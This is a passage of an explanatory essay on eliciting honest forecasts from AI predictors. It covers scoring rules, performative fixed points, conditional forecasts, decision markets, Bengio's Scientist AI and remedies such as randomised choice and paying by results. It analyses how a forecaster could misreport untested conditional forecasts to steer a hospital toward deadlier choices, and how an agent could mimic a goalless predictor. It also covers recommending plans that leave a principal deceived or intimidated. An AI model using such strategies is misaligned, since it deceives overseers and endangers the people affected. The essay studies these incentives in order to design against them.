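The principal needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast. With only one, the formula divides by zero, and no other formula would work for every q, because the expected payment is q times the payment for yes plus 1 − q times the payment for no. For any given report, that is linear in q, while (p − q)² is quadratic. With two campaigns, the chance that both succeed is q², which lets the principal estimate the quadratic term. If people can respond to a forecast in several ways, Boeken and colleagues group the outcomes by response and need at least two in each group.

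A hospital that gives the same risk figure to many similar patients could meet this requirement, but a newspaper forecasting a run on one particular bank could not. The estimates are also noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for the honest report in the table, or 25 times the 0.0064 at stake. Boeken and colleagues show that noise doesn't change the incentives of a forecaster that maximises its expected score. The noise would matter to a risk-averse person and to an AI system learning from limited data.

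The incentive to be honest can also be very weak when people respond strongly to the forecast. In the earlier example with slope 0.97, a false report of 0 lowered the true probability from 0.8 to 0.024. Paying by divergence makes honesty the best policy, but the false report lowers the forecaster's expected pay by only about 0.0006. If the principal could somehow observe enough outcomes to pay the newspaper's AI this way, the AI would receive the same expected pay for forecasting a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, because every fixed point has zero divergence. Hudson's joint scoring rule also removes the entropy term, but cancels it with a rival forecaster's score instead of using repeated outcomes.

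### Treating the outcome as given

A forecaster exploits its influence only if it considers how its report changes the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore consider procedures that hold the distribution of outcomes fixed while improving the forecast. In repeated risk minimisation, the forecaster publishes a forecast, observes the resulting distribution, and then publishes the forecast that would have scored best against that distribution. Under a strictly proper rule, each new forecast equals the true probability that the last one produced. A crowdfunding forecaster that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.82, then 0.804, then 0.8008, and approaches the honest forecast of 0.8.

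Repeated gradient descent does the same in small steps. If the forecaster follows the full slope of its expected score, it moves in the direction given by the expression from the previous section:

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p)

The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards influencing the outcome. At a forecast of 0.8 under the quadratic rule, the first part is zero and the second is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, so the forecaster raises its report. If the training software treats the outcome as a constant when calculating the gradient, the second part disappears and the forecast stays at 0.8. Ordinary supervised learning does this automatically, because it treats recorded outcomes as data. Reinforcement learning on the score each published forecast earned would restore the second part.

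These procedures don't always settle, but when they do, they settle on performatively stable forecasts, which are the fixed points. In the epidemic with a sudden policy response, repeated risk minimisation alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 1. If a forecast of p instead makes the chance of an outbreak 1 − p, repeated risk minimisation starting at 0.7 alternates between 0.7 and 0.3, although sufficiently small gradient steps lead to 0.5.

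When there are several fixed points, as in the bank-run case, the starting forecast determines which one results. Oesterheld and colleagues think this could be safer than a forecaster that picks the fixed point to serve a goal. It is harder to exploit, but the bank could still fail because of an arbitrary choice of starting forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues find a similar effect in prediction markets, where traders buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens. If each trader has little weight in the market, none can gain much by moving the price to influence the event. The price then settles close to a fixed point.

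### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Blocking the gradient doesn't stop engineers from selecting for influence in other ways. If they release several models and keep the one with the best record, they may favour a model whose forecasts made events easier to predict. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to exclude every such signal from the training of Scientist AI, a system they proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has a world model that generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses these theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Given the world model, each question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose a different answer to influence the world. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that a real neural network would only approximate this.

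Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal into formal requirements in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They train the predictor on a fixed dataset to match a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from its prior assumptions and the data. Nothing in training may reward or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, or choosing between versions of a model by their accuracy after release. Observed consequences may be used only as data for a later training run. The dataset also records most text as a claim that someone made, so that the predictor learns to estimate whether the claim is true instead of imitating the person who made it.

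For performative forecasts, the predictor must estimate f(q), the probability of the event if the system publishes q, for any q the operators might publish. A separate program looks for a fixed point, a q that equals f(q), and publishes it. In the bank-run case, the program would find 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 and choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the lowest chance of a run. If there is no fixed point, it can publish a q that is close to f(q).

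A model's starting value therefore no longer determines whether the bank survives, but somebody has to specify which outcomes are better. The predictor must also accurately predict how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

They also give an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if its probability of causing a specified harm exceeds a set threshold, even with a filter that withholds answers the predictor itself rates as too risky. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised predictors with about the same training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion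 and the factor a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They expect the factor to be modest because training never rewards harmful consequences. The theorem doesn't establish either number, and they have not yet provided an algorithm for turning raw text into the kind of dataset they need. Their result also doesn't extend to several interacting predictors or to agents built on top of one. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he hopes to build such agents with similar guarantees.

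Hudson argues against relying on a predictor that has beliefs but no goals. Nobody knows whether such a system is possible or how to produce one, and any process that selects systems for good predictions also selects agents that imitate a good predictor. An agent whose goal was to stay in use, for example, could give the same answers during training as a system with no goals. Hudson prefers to assume that the forecaster will be an agent and to look for a score that it can safely maximise.

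In terms of the bound, Hudson's objection is about how much training increases the share of dangerous predictors. An agent that gave the correct probability for every question would be no more dangerous as a predictor than the system it imitated. But an agent could misreport on a few important questions while barely increasing its training loss. If having goals helps a network predict well, training could favour such agents without rewarding harm. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could still contain a hidden optimiser. They argue that it would have to either show up in the system's explanations or sustain a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare. Nobody has tested this on a trained system of the kind they describe.

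### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A perfectly accurate forecast can still lead to a bad outcome, an issue that Boeken and colleagues credit to van Amsterdam and others (2025). Suppose a group of patients has a 60% chance of survival with an operation and 20% without it, and their hospital operates only if the forecast chance of survival is at least 30%. If the forecast is 20%, the hospital doesn't operate and the forecast is accurate. A forecast of 60% is also accurate, because the hospital then operates.

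Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster prefers to report 20%, because the expected squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.24 for the other forecast. If the principal rewards the forecaster by divergence, the forecaster is indifferent between the two forecasts. Repeated retraining keeps whichever forecast it reaches first. A model trained on records from before the operation existed would start at 20%, and the hospital's new records would keep confirming that forecast.

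Checking forecasts against outcomes wouldn't reveal the mistake, because one in five of these patients would survive, just as the model predicted. To find it, the hospital would have to ask how likely the same patients are to survive with and without the operation.

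## Forecasts for each possible action, and why one forecaster cannot be trusted with them

A conditional forecast is a set of forecasts, one for each action the principal might take. For example, a hospital might ask how likely its patients are to survive with an operation, and how likely without it. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which predicts global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

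### Fixing the action

Hudson points out that a forecast for a particular action already accounts for the principal's response, so publishing it no longer affects its accuracy.

In the epidemic example, no single forecast could be accurate. But a forecaster asked about each action separately can report that an outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it. Policymakers then choose distancing, and no outbreak follows. Both forecasts are accurate, although nobody tests the first.

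This works only if the action separates the forecast from the outcome, meaning that once we know the principal's action, knowing the forecast doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. The condition fails if the forecast also affects the outcome by another route, for instance if a frightening forecast keeps people at home whatever the government does. It can also fail if something else influences both the action and the outcome. For example, policymakers might see confidential hospital figures as well as the forecast. If they impose distancing after a mild forecast, the figures were probably alarming, so an outbreak is more likely than if they had imposed it after a severe forecast. The correct probability of an outbreak with distancing then depends on what the forecaster published.

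Boeken and colleagues prove that if the principal knows only which things can influence which, separation is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that there is one accurate conditional forecast. When separation fails, they can construct a world in which every forecast makes itself inaccurate. The principal can sometimes restore separation by asking about more conditions, such as distancing with and without people staying at home voluntarily. If the list of actions is too coarse, the forecast can still influence the outcome other than through the action.

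### The lie that nobody tests

A forecaster may have no reason to report an accurate conditional forecast, even if one exists. In an example from *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011), a broadcaster with one free slot asks how likely each of two new shows is to draw ten million viewers. Only one show can air, so the broadcaster will never find out how the other would have done. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that ordinary proper scoring rules fail here because the principal (in this case, the broadcaster) takes only one action and so observes an outcome from only one of the forecast distributions.

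The standard example comes from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A principal wants outcome 1, which has a 0.5 chance under action 1 and a 0.25 chance under action 2. The principal asks for a forecast for each action, takes the action with the higher reported chance of outcome 1, and scores the forecast for that action with the logarithmic rule.

| Reported chance under action 1 | Reported chance under action 2 | Action taken | True chance of outcome 1 | Expected score |
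|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.562 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.815 |

The first row is the honest report. In the second, the forecaster understates the chance of success under action 1, so the principal takes action 2, and the forecaster scores higher because the result of action 2 is easier to predict. The false forecast doesn't lower its score, since the principal never takes action 1. The third row shows that it matters which forecast is false. If the forecaster instead overstates the chance of success under action 2, the principal still takes action 2, but the false forecast is then scored against the outcome, and the forecaster scores lower than with the honest report.

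The lie in the second row doesn't have to be large, since any figure below 0.25 for action 1 works equally well. The principal wouldn't discover the lie by keeping records, either. Over 1,000 similar decisions, it would take action 2 every time and get outcome 1 about 250 times, just as the forecaster predicted. With honest forecasts, it would have got outcome 1 about 500 times.

The lie also scores better under the quadratic rule, where its expected squared error is 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for the honest report. Boeken and colleagues describe a similar case with two roads. If traffic on Route A is hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there, send every driver to the more predictable Route B, and score well by forecasting Route B accurately.

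With two outcomes and a symmetric scoring rule, the forecaster expects its highest score when the principal takes the action whose chance of success is farthest from one half. If every action is more likely than not to succeed, this is also the best action, and the forecaster has no reason to lie. If every action will probably fail, it is the worst action, so a single forecaster's conditional forecasts are least trustworthy in this case. Suppose three treatments for a rare cancer succeed in 5%, 15% and 30% of cases. The forecaster expects to score best if doctors use the first, and it can get them to do so by reporting 5% for that treatment and 4% for the other two.

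### The hospital example

Hudson compares the two ways of asking using the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance of dying is 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

Suppose first that the hospital asks for one unconditional forecast. If the forecaster reports 90%, the patients get extra care and 20% die. If it reports 20%, they get no extra care and 90% die. No forecast is accurate. If the hospital kept retraining a model on its records, the model's forecasts would swing back and forth across the threshold, and a forecaster that looks for the best-scoring report would behave even worse.

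| Forecast chance of dying | Extra care? | True chance of dying | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | No | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 0.70 | No | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 0.71 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The forecaster's best report is exactly 70%. This is the highest forecast that still keeps patients from getting extra care, so it is the closest the forecaster can get to the 90% death rate that results.

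Suppose the hospital asks for the chance of dying with and without extra care, and chooses the option with the lower chance. The honest answers are 20% with extra care and 90% without. The hospital then gives the extra care, and the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the forecaster instead reports 95% with extra care and 90% without, the hospital withholds the care, and the expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The forecaster prefers the second report because its expected error is lower, even though 90 of every 100 patients die instead of 20.

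Asking for a forecast for each action makes an accurate forecast possible, but it also makes the forecaster's dishonesty harder to detect. With a single forecast, the hospital would notice that 90% of patients were dying when the forecast was 70%. With conditional forecasts, the death rate matches the forecast for the care that patients received. Doctors might still refuse to believe that extra care raises the risk of death, which offers some protection. That protection is weaker when the forecaster knows far more than the principal about what each action would do, which is also when the principal most needs its forecasts.

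### What a principal can reasonably ask for

A principal who always responds to a given report with the same action can't make the forecaster strictly prefer honesty about every action. Suppose the forecaster believes action 1 has a 0.5 chance of success, and its belief about action 2 might be 0.25 or 0.1. The principal takes action 1 after either report, so each report's expected score doesn't depend on which belief the forecaster holds. If one report had a higher expected score, the forecaster would submit it even when it held the other belief. A proper rule doesn't allow this, so the two reports must have equal expected scores, and the forecaster loses nothing by reporting 0.1 when it believes 0.25.

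The principal can still aim for something weaker, because it may not care about false forecasts for actions it was right to reject. A scoring rule and a decision rule are together quasi-strictly proper if they get the principal to take the best action and the forecaster to report honestly for that action, and give the forecaster no incentive to lie about the others. Chen and Kash define the forecaster's side of this precisely. Let P be its true beliefs about all the actions, Q any report it might submit, and V(P, Q) the expected score of reporting Q when it believes P. A quasi-strictly proper rule satisfies

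V(P, P) ≥ V(P, Q) for every Q

and the inequality is strict whenever Q contains a false forecast for an action that the principal might take after receiving Q.

Chen and Kash worded the definition this way to allow for ties. Suppose both actions have a 0.5 chance of success and the forecaster reports 0.4 for action 1 and 0.5 for action 2. The principal takes action 2, for which the forecast is honest, and neither party is worse off than under a fully honest report. Othman and Sandholm's earlier definition didn't allow for such ties, so the scoring rule they designed to meet it failed.

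### Othman and Sandholm's theorem

Under the max decision rule, a principal always takes the action with the most favourable forecast. In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper when the principal decides this way. As Hudson puts it, this means in practice that a principal with one forecaster and a symmetric scoring rule can't always identify and take the action it most prefers.

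For two outcomes, the convex function G shows why. If the principal takes an action with chance p of success and the forecaster has reported p honestly, the forecaster's expected score is G(p). The forecaster can get the principal to take almost any action by reporting lower chances of success for the others. It will refrain only if actions more likely to succeed never give it a lower expected score, so G must never fall as p rises. But a symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so G(p) = G(1 − p). If G never falls and is equal at 0.25 and 0.75, it must be flat between them. The same holds for every such pair, so G is flat everywhere and the forecaster has no incentive to report any chance honestly.

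The two-action example therefore applies to every symmetric strictly proper rule. G is equal at 0.25 and 0.75, and lower at 0.5 because it is strictly convex, so the forecaster always prefers action 2.

The problem remains when there are more outcomes. If the principal's favourite outcome is less likely than its least favourite, swapping their probabilities doesn't change the expected score under a symmetric rule. By strict convexity, an equal mixture of the original and swapped distributions has a lower expected score. If one action leads to the mixture and another to the original, the forecaster prefers the original even though the principal prefers the mixture.

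### Why not drop symmetry?

The theorem doesn't rule out asymmetric rules, and Othman and Sandholm found one that works for two outcomes. Chen and Kash derive it from G(p) = p², where p is the reported chance of the better outcome under the action taken. The forecaster receives 2p − p² if the better outcome occurs and −p² if it doesn't. This equals a bonus of 1 when the better outcome occurs, minus the squared error of the forecast. In the two-action example, the honest report now has an expected score of 0.5² = 0.25, compared with 0.25² = 0.0625 for the lie that leads to action 2. The bonus outweighs the gain from predictability, so the forecaster expects a higher score when the principal takes the action more likely to produce the better outcome.

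To pay the bonus, the principal must say which of two outcomes is better. When there are more than two, the principal must also say how much better some are than others. Chen and Kash extend the rule to any number of outcomes by having the principal assign a numerical utility to each.

If the utilities leave out something the principal cares about, the forecaster again has a reason to lie. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two operations and assigns a utility of 1 to survival and 0 to death.

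| | Full recovery | Survival with severe disability | Death | Expected score if honest and performed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Operation B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 |

The doctors would choose A if they saw these figures, because they care about disability as well as survival. But the forecaster's score depends only on the chance of survival, which is 0.8 under A and 0.9 under B. It does better by understating the chance of full recovery under A, so that the doctors choose B. It can report honestly about B, and nobody will test its forecast for A because the doctors won't choose A.

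A hospital could correct this particular mistake by giving disability its own utility, but Hudson prefers symmetric rules because it is difficult to list everything that matters. With a symmetric rule, the principal only has to look at the forecasts and decide which action it prefers. That may also be hard, since a forecast of everything that matters about a large decision would be enormous, but the principal doesn't have to express its values as a formula first. Other researchers have used a single forecaster and either rewarded it according to the utility of the result or chosen actions partly at random, so that any forecast might be tested.

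### When the principal's response is unknown

Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule depends on the principal taking the action with the most favourable forecast. Real principals often choose differently. For example, a company might take a risky action only if the action's chance of success reaches some minimum, and otherwise choose a safer one.

Suppose the principal in the two-action example takes action 1 only if the reported chance of success is at least 0.6, and otherwise takes action 2. The forecaster receives the squared-error score plus the bonus of 1 for outcome 1. If it honestly reports 0.5 for action 1, the principal takes action 2 and the expected score is 0.0625. If it reports 0.6, the principal takes action 1 and the expected score is 0.24, which is 0.25 minus a 0.01 penalty for the error. The forecaster therefore exaggerates, even though the bonus makes it prefer the same outcome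 as the principal.

Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers both symmetric and asymmetric classical scoring rules, which compare the forecast for the action taken with the outcome that followed. It requires only that, for some pair of distributions, an inaccurate forecast for the first scores higher than an honest forecast for the second but lower than an honest forecast for the first. In the example, the inaccurate forecast scores 0.24, which is between the honest scores of 0.0625 and 0.25. The ordinary logarithmic and quadratic rules meet this requirement too, because a small error lowers the score only slightly and some outcomes are much easier to predict than others.

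For any such rule, Boeken and colleagues construct a principal who takes the higher-scoring action only after receiving that inaccurate forecast, so the forecaster scores highest by submitting it. The forecast still affects the outcome only through the action, so an accurate conditional forecast exists, but the forecaster scores lower by reporting it.

In Othman and Sandholm's result, the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, and the forecaster can be honest about that action while lying about the one rejected. In the theorem by Boeken and colleagues, the false forecast is about the action the principal takes. This is less damaging in one respect, because repeated outcomes can expose the error. The principal who received a forecast of 0.6 would eventually notice that the action succeeded only half the time. But the theorem also means that no classical rule is safe for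 a principal who may respond to forecasts in any way, even if the principal has written down its values perfectly.

Randomizing the choice does not by itself avoid the theorem. Suppose the same principal tosses a coin, follows its usual threshold on heads, and picks one of the two actions at random on tails. Both actions now have a positive chance of being tested. But the principal takes action 1 only 25% of the time if the forecaster is honest, for an expected score of 0.109, and 75% of the time if the forecaster reports 0.6, for an expected score of 0.196. To give the forecaster a reason to be honest, the principal must also change how it scores the forecast for the action taken.

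Rewarding the forecaster for accuracy alone, with the divergence estimates that Boeken and colleagues propose, removes the gain from these lies. With the threshold of 0.6, the forecaster would lose 0.01 on average by exaggerating and could do no better than report 0.5. But when the principal takes the action with the best forecast, the honest report and the false one that leads to action 2 both have zero divergence, so the forecaster is indifferent between them. The principal then gets the better action only if the forecaster happens to report honestly.

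## Two remedies with one forecaster: choosing at random and paying by results

Even if the principal gives every action some chance of selection, a forecaster can still gain by making the more predictable action more likely to be chosen. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) removes this gain by changing the score as well as the way the action is chosen. Alternatively, the principal can choose without randomizing and pay the forecaster a share of what the principal gains from the decision.

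### Dividing the score by the probability of the action

After reading the forecasts, the principal assigns each action a probability above zero and picks one at random according to those probabilities. It scores the forecast for the chosen action with an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule, then divides the score by that action's probability.

Write d₁ and d₂ for the probabilities of two actions, and E₁ and E₂ for the expected ordinary scores of the forecasts for them. The forecaster's expected payment is

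d₁ × (E₁ / d₁) + d₂ × (E₂ / d₂) = E₁ + E₂

The forecaster can still change d₁ and d₂ through its report, but they cancel, so it gains nothing by changing them. E₁ depends only on the forecast for action 1 and on what action 1 would do, so E₁ is highest when that forecast is honest. The same is true for E₂ and for every further action.

In the standard two-action example, outcome 1 has a 0.5 chance under action 1 and a 0.25 chance under action 2. Suppose the principal scores forecasts with the logarithmic rule, and takes the action with the better forecast with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01.

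| | Honest report (0.50 and 0.25) | False report (0.20 and 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of action 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Expected score of the forecast for action 1 | −0.693 | −0.916 |
| Expected score of the forecast for action 2 | −0.562 | −0.562 |
| Expected payment without division | −0.692 | −0.566 |
| Expected payment with division | −1.255 | −1.479 |

Without the division, the forecaster would still gain from the lie, because the principal tests it only once in a hundred times. Dividing by that probability multiplies the score for the rare action by 100, so on average the lie lowers the forecaster's score as much as if the principal tested it every time.

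*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students who know which questions the assistant usually grades will neglect the rest. They will prepare evenly only if the assistant might grade any question and gives the rarely graded ones proportionately more weight.

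This is a stronger result than quasi-strict properness, because the forecaster expects a lower score if it lies about any action, including those the principal is right to reject. It works with symmetric scoring rules, so the principal doesn't have to put a value on each outcome. It also works for a principal with an unusual way of choosing, such as the one who demanded a reported chance of at least 0.6, provided that every action still has some chance of being chosen. The principal can even set the probabilities after reading the forecasts, as long as they are all above zero and it uses them in the scoring.

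The randomness is hard to avoid, because nobody can test a forecast for an action that has no chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues find that, with a single forecaster, a decision rule can exclude an action after certain reports, but some almost identical report always leaves every action possible. They doubt that this exception has any practical use.

### What the randomness costs

The principal must sometimes take an action that it believes is bad. This does little harm in the two-action example, where a 1% chance of taking action 2 lowers the overall chance of outcome 1 from 0.5 to 0.4975. In the intensive care unit, where 20% of patients die with extra care and 90% without it, withholding it from a random 1% would kill about seven more patients in every thousand. The harm also grows with the number of actions. A principal with 1,000 options who gives each rejected one a probability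 of only 0.01% will take a rejected option about 10% of the time.

Once the principal has read the forecasts, it has an incentive to skip the lottery and take the best action. Chen and colleagues call the required behaviour "simply not credible", because managers prefer to hire the faster developer. If the forecaster expects the principal to back out, the incentive to be honest can disappear. Suppose the principal divides by 0.01 but takes the rejected action only 0.2% of the time. The honest report then has an expected payment of −0.811, which is lower than the false report's −0.750, so the forecaster lies.

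The same arithmetic shows why the principal must know its own probabilities, and Hudson doubts that people know theirs. A computer that draws from a list can record them exactly, but a committee can't say how likely it was to decide otherwise. Boeken and colleagues consider estimating the probabilities from past choices, but the estimate of the divisor would have to be right on average, and they don't know whether an estimator like that exists.

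The payments are also very noisy. In the table, the honest report has an expected payment of −1.255 with a standard deviation of about 7.3, while lying lowers the expected payment by only 0.22. Even the average payment over 1,000 decisions would typically vary by about that much by chance. A forecaster that knows its expected payment can ignore the noise, but an AI system learning from its scores can't. If the rejected action has a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen, the system will make about a million forecasts before it is scored on that action. Hudson concludes that arbitrarily small probabilities need arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

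### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 to get such forecasts from many people. The principal opens one prediction market for each action, reads the final forecasts, takes one action, and cancels the markets for the other actions. In the version Chen and colleagues study, traders revise the forecast in turn, and each receives the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced.

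They give the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market's forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B, and the last trader believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the trader only raises the forecast for A to 70%, the manager still hires B and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also lowers the forecast for B to 65%, the manager hires A and, with minus the squared error as the score, the trader expects to earn 0.01. So, unlike a lone forecaster, a trader wants the manager to choose the action for which the trader has most improved the forecast, even if another action is more predictable.

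Dividing by the probability of the hire solves this problem too. The trader now expects to gain 0.01 by correcting A and to lose 0.0225 by giving a false figure for B, however likely each is to be hired. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), traders don't need to know the decision rule, as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. But the guarantee covers only one trade at a time. Someone who trades repeatedly may profit by misleading the others first and correcting them later.

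The manager's budget limits how nearly certain the choice can be. Suppose both markets opened at 50% and closed at 70% for A and 80% for B, and the manager pays $1,000 per point of score. If the manager hires A and A finishes on time, the traders in that market have together earned 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 points, or $160 before dividing by the probability of hiring A. If that probability is 1%, the manager must be able to pay $16,000. At 0.1%, the amount is $160,000, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

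Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) ran a real market of this kind in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17. Payoffs were inversely proportional to a study's chance of selection, so a study drawn from those 17 paid 8.5 times the normal amount.

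Ten of the top 12 studies replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. The correlation between price and result was 0.505 (p = 0.008), which the team called "suggestive evidence" because it had set a threshold of 0.005 in advance. The traders' prices therefore helped predict which studies would replicate. But the team ran no comparison market without the random draw, so the experiment can't show whether the draw kept traders honest. Randomising was also easy to justify here, because repeating a middling study wastes some money but harms nobody.

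*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) also applies random choice to learning agents. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), Wang and Pfeiffer look for a way to avoid random choice. Their principal has private evidence about one of the actions, such as a customer survey for one of two products. It asks the agents to forecast what that evidence shows and scores them against it. The scores don't depend on which product the principal launches, so it can simply launch the better one.

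In their simulations, evidence is favourable with probability 2/3 if a product would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An agent who gives a product a 2/3 chance of success should forecast favourable evidence with probability 5/9, and the principal can calculate the 2/3 from that forecast. Agents trained this way performed about as well as a statistical model with access to everyone's evidence. The method requires the principal to have independent evidence whose relation to success it knows or can learn. It rewards a forecaster only for knowledge that helps predict that evidence, so it would elicit little from a system that foresaw consequences the evidence didn't reflect.

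### A share of the result

A firm choosing between solar and wind energy could instead offer one expert a percentage of the profit and ask which to choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) analyse such payments in *Decision Scoring Rules*. The principal (here, the firm) follows the expert's recommendation, and the expert's pay rises with the principal's utility.

In the two-action example, let outcome 1 be worth 1 to the principal and outcome 2 be worth 0, with the forecaster's pay in the same units. The principal again takes the action with the better forecast. The last column adds a reward for accuracy.

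| Report for action 1 | Report for action 2 | Action taken | Expected pay, share only | Expected pay, share plus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.650 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.642 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.618 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.4125 |

If the share is its only payment, the forecaster wants the principal to take action 1, but it earns the same amount for any report above 0.25 for that action. The principal therefore makes the right decision but learns little about what to expect from it.

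Oesterheld and Conitzer get a more precise forecast by selling shares instead of giving them away. Suppose a whole share pays 1 if outcome 1 occurs, and the principal sells it in tiny fractions at a price that rises steadily from 0 to 1. A forecaster that expects a 0.5 chance of outcome 1 buys until the price reaches 0.5, so the amount it buys reveals its forecast. It then holds half a share, which is worth 0.25 on average and cost 0.125. Its expected profit is therefore 0.125, compared with 0.031 under action 2, so it still prefers action 1. Doubling these payments gives the asymmetric rule that Othman and Sandholm found for two outcomes.

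With three or more outcomes, the purchase reveals only the expected utility. Suppose full recovery is worth 1, survival with disability 0.5, and death 0. Chances of 40%, 40% and 20% give an expected utility of 0.6, and so do chances of 50%, 20% and 30%. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a rule gets the expert to recommend the best action whatever the expert believes, it can't pay more for reporting the true set of chances than for reporting a false set with the same expected utility. Any extra reward for getting the details right would, in some cases, tempt the expert to recommend an operation with more predictable results.

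Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the principal knows in advance that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ. The forecaster then receives the utility plus Δ times a strictly proper score between 0 and 1. If it steers the principal towards a worse but more predictable action, it gains at most Δ from the score and loses more than Δ in expected utility.

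In the example, the expected utilities differ by 0.25, so a weight of 0.2 is safe. With 1 minus the squared error as the score, the forecaster earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 by being honest and 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.4125 by steering. Exaggerating or understating the chance for action 1 now also slightly reduces the forecaster's reward, as the table shows.

With this score and two outcomes worth 1 and 0, the principal doesn't need to know the gap, because any weight below 1 keeps the forecaster's preferences in the right order. With more outcomes, the gap matters. Suppose one treatment leads to full recovery (worth 1) or death (worth 0) with equal chances, and another always leaves a disability that the principal values at 0.46. With a weight of 0.2 and the corresponding score for three outcomes, an honest forecaster earns an average of 0.65 from the first treatment and 0.66 from the second,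 so it steers the principal to the worse treatment. A weight below 0.04 would prevent this, but then overstating a chance by ten percentage points would reduce the forecaster's average earnings by less than 0.0004. Boeken and colleagues suggest using the rule where a large gap is plausible, as with a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign.

### Using either remedy with a capable AI system

A forecaster paid by results has a goal in the world, which is to make the principal's measured utility as high as possible. If the principal writes the utility function down beforehand, the forecaster has no incentive to protect anything it leaves out. In the earlier case of two operations, where the hospital's utility function ignored disability, a forecaster with a share in the result would also prefer operation B. It could even claim that nearly all B's survivors recover fully without reducing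 its payment, because the claim leaves the expected utility unchanged. The doctors would have relied on the detailed forecast to notice that the utility function ignored disability, but the payment doesn't reward the forecaster for getting those details right.

The principal could do without a formula by reporting afterwards how satisfied it is, but the forecaster would then do best by recommending whatever leads to the most favourable report. Hudson objects that an outcome may change the principal's values or its ability to report them. Suppose one plan has a 60% chance of really succeeding, and another has a 90% chance of leaving the principal deceived, dependent or intimidated enough to report success. The forecaster earns more by recommending the second. A person advising a firm rarely has such options, but a system much more capable than its principal might.

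Randomised choice avoids both difficulties because the principal never has to state its values. But some of the actions may be catastrophic, and even a small chance of taking one may be too high. The principal could rule those actions out first, but with a single forecaster it would have to identify them from the forecasts. The forecaster could then remove any action by reporting that it would be a disaster, and nobody would test the report. Ruling actions out works better if the principal can recognise the dangerous ones without help, or has several forecasters.

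Both remedies also assume that the forecaster cares only about its reward. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows how a principal can compensate an expert who has a personal interest in the decision. However, an exact scheme requires full knowledge of what the expert wants, and few principals could claim to know that about an AI system.

Where the stakes are lower, each remedy has its use. Randomising suits decisions that a computer makes many times, with recorded probabilities and mistakes that are easy to reverse, such as which study to replicate or which version of a web page to show. It is the better choice when the principal wants accurate forecasts for the rejected actions too, or would have run some trials anyway. Payment by results suits a single large decision that nobody would make at random, provided that the principal cares mainly about something measurable,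 like profit, and the adviser can't tamper with the measurement. It also works when the principal follows an odd decision rule. If the principal takes action 1 only when its reported chance is at least 0.6, an adviser with a share in the result will exaggerate the forecast, but the principal will take the better action.

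## The joint scoring rule: how paying forecasters against each other removes the incentive to steer

The two remedies for a single forecaster require the principal either to sometimes take a bad action at random or to put a value on the result. Hudson's joint scoring rule requires neither, but it needs at least two forecasters. The principal pays each forecaster according to how much better its forecast was than the others'.

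### A score measured against rivals

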